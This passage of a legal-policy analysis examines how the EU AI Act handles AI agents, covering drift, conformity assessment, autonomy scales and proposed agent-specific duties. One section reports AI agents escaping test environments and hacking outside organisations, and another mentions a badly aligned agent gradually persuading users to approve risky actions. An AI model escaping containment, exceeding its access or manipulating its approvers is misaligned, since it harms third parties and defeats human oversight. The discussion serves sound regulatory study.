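The CV agent might keep notes on which applicants the recruiters go on to hire. After a year, these notes could lead it to score applicants with career gaps lower than it did when the provider tested it, even though nobody has retrained the model or installed an update.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

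Nannini and colleagues apply this to agents. Choosing between documented tools or looking up documents is not a modification, as long as the provider anticipated this behaviour, tested it and assessed its risks. If the agent's model keeps learning from new data in ways the provider did not assess, that may well be a substantial modification. The hardest case is unplanned drift, such as the CV agent's changing scores or an agent finding a new way to combine its tools.

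They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot comply with the Act if its drift cannot be traced. Without a record of what the agent remembered and which tools and rules it was using, the provider cannot tell whether a change in the scores is random variation or a real departure from the behaviour it assessed. It therefore cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. This holds whether or not the drift is a substantial modification, because the provider has no way of finding out.

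The conclusion is persuasive, but Nannini and colleagues overstate it when they call it the current legal position. The high-risk rules for uses like recruitment do not apply until December 2027, so they do not yet keep such an agent off the market. The conclusion also concerns poor records, which a provider can improve. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment and setting thresholds that trigger a review. They acknowledge that nobody has yet published adequate methods for measuring drift when several agents work together.

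A harder problem is that the product law on which the Act is based fits gradual drift poorly. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, treats a software change as a substantial modification if the first risk assessment did not anticipate how it alters the product, the change increases or alters the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. This test suits an update that a company releases on a particular date, but drift may involve no new release. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the "deepest structural tension" in the current framework. It has more to do with adaptiveness than with autonomy. The CV agent's notes could change its scores even if a recruiter approved every decision, while an unsupervised agent with no memory might not drift at all.

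### Agents that escaped from tests

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was making inquiries. Lawyers soon questioned whether the Act applied, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

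Their doubts concern Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the developer places the model or system on the market or puts the system into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a simulation by accident does not fit that description well.

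The Commission has not publicly set out a full legal argument. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Article 55(1)(b) gives this view some support because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use.

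Article 55 binds providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. If either company later released the model it was testing, the Commission could reasonably argue that the company's risk assessment should have covered the tests. That argument is much weaker if the model never left the company. Recital 97 suggests that a model used only for internal processes does not count as on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The companies might meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet once an agent has broken into another organisation's computers.

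Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was "currently assessing" the companies' replies. The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The dispute is about when a model is placed on the market, and the agents' autonomy makes no difference to it. If the agents had escaped from a product already on sale in the EU, the exemption for testing before release would not have protected the companies. A simple chatbot that could not hack anyone would raise the same question about the exemption if it leaked data during a laboratory test.

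## Proposals to treat agents separately or by level of autonomy

Few of the Act's critics want to rewrite Article 3(1). Most accept that it covers agents and seek other remedies. The EU could leave the law unchanged and use guidance and standards to explain how it applies to agents. It could create duties specific to agents, but it would then need a legal definition of an agent. Or it could increase duties with the level of autonomy, which would require a way to measure autonomy.

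### Keeping the definition and adding guidance

The European Commission has in effect chosen guidance, since it considers the existing definitions sufficient. After AI agents escaped from tests in summer 2026, the EU still maintained in September that its rules already give regulators the tools they need, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

Nannini and colleagues make the best case for leaving the definition alone. They argue that the Act regulates "AI systems, not architectural patterns". Most agents today share one design, in which a language model calls tools. But the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a definition of agents written then would probably be outdated now.

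They also argue that an agent's risk depends much less on its design than on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. They therefore advise providers to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Providers would need this inventory regardless of how the law classified the agent.

The EU has departed from technological neutrality before. Hacker and Holweg point out that the legislature added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations because such models have no predetermined use and did not fit a scheme based on intended purpose. General-purpose agents fit that scheme badly for the same reason. The EU can add a new category, as it did for general-purpose models, but that category also created an uncertain boundary between models and systems.

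Guidance would cost firms little because it would not change the Act, and it could settle some real doubts. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that trains a company's staff on the job. Annex III covers education and vocational training institutions, but it is unclear whether the company counts as one. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That study predates the final Act, so the share may be lower now.

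But Commission guidance cannot create duties. The high-risk rules will still not apply to the coding agent that installs security updates around the world, because Annex III does not list that use. Standards are also limited. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the accuracy standard for high-risk systems provides metrics and methods but sets no minimum accuracy that a system must reach before a firm can sell it.

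### Giving agents their own duties

In their abstract, Hacker and Holweg call for a "fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", the software that divides a job among several agents and combines their results. They also want the law to treat agents as AI systems "with distinct obligations". Their actual proposals for the Act are more modest, and none places a duty on the orchestration layer.

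They first propose a mandatory oversight schedule for autonomous agents in high-risk uses. New rules or guidance under Article 26 would set minimum intervals between reviews, specify what the deployer must review and require a record of the results. The schedule would help address the complaint that deployers need not carry out complex oversight arrangements, at least if it were binding.

The second concerns people who put a general agent to a regulated use. Under EU product law, software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose, so a general agent that a doctor uses for diagnosis might never come under the high-risk rules for medical products. Hacker and Holweg think Article 25(1)(c) already makes the doctor the provider of a high-risk system, but they want guidelines or, preferably, an amendment to confirm it.

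A doctor or firm that becomes a provider in this way has to meet duties on matters such as training data, which only the company behind the model has information about. Negotiators removed general-purpose model providers from the duty to cooperate in Article 25(2), and the third proposal would put them back. Both the second and third proposals would help anyone who repurposes a general AI system. Only the oversight schedule applies specifically to agents, and it would need a legal test for which systems are "autonomous agents".

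Hacker and Holweg also consider whether the Act needs a new category, "GPAI agents" (general-purpose AI agents). It would cover "base agents", which other firms build into their own products, such as an agent for evaluating people that customers could use for job applicants, students or patients. Whoever assembled a base agent would have duties like those of a model provider, adapted to risks such as unsafe tool use and errors that spread through a long series of actions.

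Their main argument for the category is that it is more efficient to deal with a shared risk once, at the source, than in every product built on the agent. The software around the model can also create risks that the model's provider never assessed. And an agent may be dangerous because of its tools and wide use, even if its model is too small for the Act's strictest model rules.

The case against treating agents separately is that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already regulates, and that another layer of duties would burden the many small firms that build agents on other companies' models. Other EU laws also cover some of the risk, including product liability rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

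They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform and that the base agent is still more theoretical than observed. They would revisit the question during the Commission's scheduled review of the Act, and in the meantime they want guidelines and standards to address agents explicitly. Their position on a new category is therefore close to that of Nannini and colleagues.

The coding agent example is the best argument against waiting, because the main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act do not apply until 11 December 2027. Those duties concern cybersecurity, so they might not help if the agent installed a secure update that deleted people's files. Product liability law might compensate the owners, but only after they had lost their files.

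A new category for agents also has little political support. Lawmakers could have used the Digital Omnibus to define agents in 2026, but the Act still contains no definition. They aimed to simplify the Act, and the European Parliament adopted its amendments by 569 votes to 45, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

### Regulating what surrounds the agent

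*Regulating AI Agents* criticizes the Act more harshly than Hacker and Holweg do, but its lessons for lawmakers don't include a separate category for agents either. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt think the law should focus more on the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what an agent can do. They suggest looking to contract law, tort law (which covers compensation for harm) and financial regulation, but leave the details to future work.

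If the risk depends on permissions that a customer grants after the sale, a separate legal category for agents would probably achieve little. The paper mentions recent laws in California and New York that attach duties to the developer instead of the product. These laws avoid the problem of classifying agents, but they apply only to large developers and could miss a dangerous agent from a small company.

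The paper also points out that the firms that make an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. One example is the payment service that carries out the refund agent's commands. The Act relies mostly on contracts to ensure that such firms share information, and it does so only for high-risk systems. As a starting point, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that the Act already requires.

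Their last lesson is that regulators need to see how agents behave in use, because reports filed before a product goes on sale soon go out of date. This monitoring requires staff, and new duties of any kind would add to the AI Office's work. The Office reportedly had 125 staff at the end of 2025, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 200 people working on the Act. It pays its senior technical staff a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

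### Scales of autonomy

The Commission's scientific and ethics advisory groups called in November 2026 for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). This goes further than the Act because it treats high autonomy as a reason for stronger safeguards even where a use is not high-risk.

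To write this into law, the EU would need a scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose one with five levels. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. The refund agent could work at any of them:

| Level | User's role | How the refund agent might work |
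| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Drafts a reply when a clerk asks for one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the complaints with a clerk, who can take over its work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Handles the complaints itself but asks for the clerk's advice |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or a refund exceeds €50 |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone, while the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

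Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They suggest "autonomy certificates", issued by an outside body such as a government agency, a non-profit or a company. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and working environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it does not exceed that level, and the body would run its own tests. Feng and colleagues do not propose that the law attach duties to the level of autonomy.

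In those tests, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, a helper gives it increasing help, starting with simple approvals, until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. This method seems to undermine the distinction between autonomy and capability. Claude ran Anthropic's vending machine largely by itself and lost money, so it might have needed a lot of help to pass and received a low level, even though a regulator would worry most about an agent that works alone and performs badly.

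The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is for organisations that build their own agents, already uses these levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, also describes a rival scale that names levels after the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3, whereas Feng and colleagues apply those names to the user in the reverse order. A law that referred to "level 3 agents" would therefore have to specify which scale it was using.

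The OECD's February 2026 paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, is descriptive. It collects the features that existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI mention most often and compares them with the OECD's definition of an AI system. Its stated aim is to clarify the concepts for researchers and policymakers. According to Nannini and colleagues, it recommends distinguishing agentic systems by adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact as well as autonomy.

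*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, is the clearest proposal for legal use. It also has five levels, but they are meant mainly for deciding who should be liable when an agent causes harm. At the lower levels, liability would stay largely with the user, and at higher levels it would move towards the developer. At level 5, lawmakers might consider making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

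The model for this is British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driving seat is not responsible for how the car drives itself. Interface accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because Britain requires official authorisation before a self-driving car goes on the road and no similar regime exists for agents. Users might also deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected someone else to pay, so Interface would not release them from liability entirely.

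### Two difficult cases

Feng and colleagues describe two agents that are a good test of both a separate category for agents and a scale of autonomy. One can only use a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and does many calculations without supervision. The other has many tools and asks its user for feedback before it acts. The contrast is sharper if the second agent can move a company's money and delete its files, but must get approval for every step.

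If the law defined agents by their ability to act, as the Commission's working definition does, it would probably include both the calculator agent and the agent with access to the company's money. The calculator agent would qualify because it issues function calls, which the Commission gives as its example of an action. Its provider would then have the same extra duties as the other agent's provider, even though the calculator agent can do little harm.

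A definition based on independence could wrongly exclude a powerful agent if a person checks its every step. *Regulating AI Agents* describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals with "only limited human oversight", so such an agent might not qualify. The description by Nannini and colleagues would not settle whether it does, because they describe agents as working without approval for each step but also include those that need approval for every action.

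A scale does no better if it measures only autonomy:

| | Calculator agent | Powerful agent that asks first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible harm | Small | Large, if someone approves a bad step |
| Category based on ability to act | Probably included | Included |
| Category based on independence | Probably included, unless its goals are too simple | Probably missed |
| Level of autonomy | High | Low |

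The low level is partly justified, because a careful person who checks each step can prevent a lot of harm. But Feng and colleagues warn that users may start approving actions without paying attention, and that a badly aligned agent could gradually persuade them to approve risky ones. They also point out that an agent needing only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one needing none.

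They account for the difference between the two agents by separating autonomy from "agency", which they say depends partly on the tools an agent can use. The calculator agent has high autonomy and low agency, and the powerful one the reverse. A sensible law would have to consider both. Interface tries to combine them in a single scale that covers an agent's range of functions, who controls it and what it can access. But the calculator agent would be near the bottom of that scale for functions and access and near the top for control, so its overall level is unclear.

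### Settings that change after the sale

Even with a better scale, the provider may not know an agent's level when selling it. In Feng and colleagues' level 4 example, users choose before each request which actions need their approval. The same product could therefore be at level 3 for one customer and level 5 for another, if its settings allowed it. But the Act requires a provider to work out its duties before the product goes on the market.

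The law could grade an agent by the highest level its settings allow, much as an autonomy certificate would. Any agent with an option to run without asking for approval would then be graded at the top level, even if most customers never used that option. Some providers would remove the option, which Interface would probably welcome, since it hopes stricter treatment of level 5 would encourage developers to build in approvals. But shops that could safely let an agent issue small refunds overnight would lose a useful product.

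Customers can also connect new tools to an agent. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a change in an agent's tools or environment can invalidate its certificate, which the developer must then renew, although minor changes might go through a faster procedure. This could work for an agent with a fixed set of tools, but it would be very slow for an office assistant that thousands of companies connect to their own software.

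Alternatively, the duties could depend on the level of autonomy at which the customer uses the agent. A shop that raised its agent's refund limit from €50 to €500 might then take on some of the provider's duties, just as a company can now become a provider by changing an agent's purpose. The shop would often lack the information to carry out those duties. The effective level of autonomy can also rise without any change to the settings, for example when a clerk starts approving every refund without reading it.

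Levels of autonomy seem more useful for liability than for duties that apply before a sale. A court can look back at how a shop had set up its agent when something went wrong, if someone kept a record. But the provider has to choose the agent's tests and safeguards before knowing how customers will use it.

Hacker and Holweg propose a contract-law approach that copes better with changing settings. Whoever uses an agent would choose a standard grade of authority for it. The agent would show this grade to people as a colour, like a traffic light, and send it to other agents in machine-readable form. The refund agent could signal to a customer's shopping agent that it may grant refunds of up to €50. If the shopping agent then got it to promise €500, the promise would not bind the shop. If the shop raised the limit, it would only have to update the signal.
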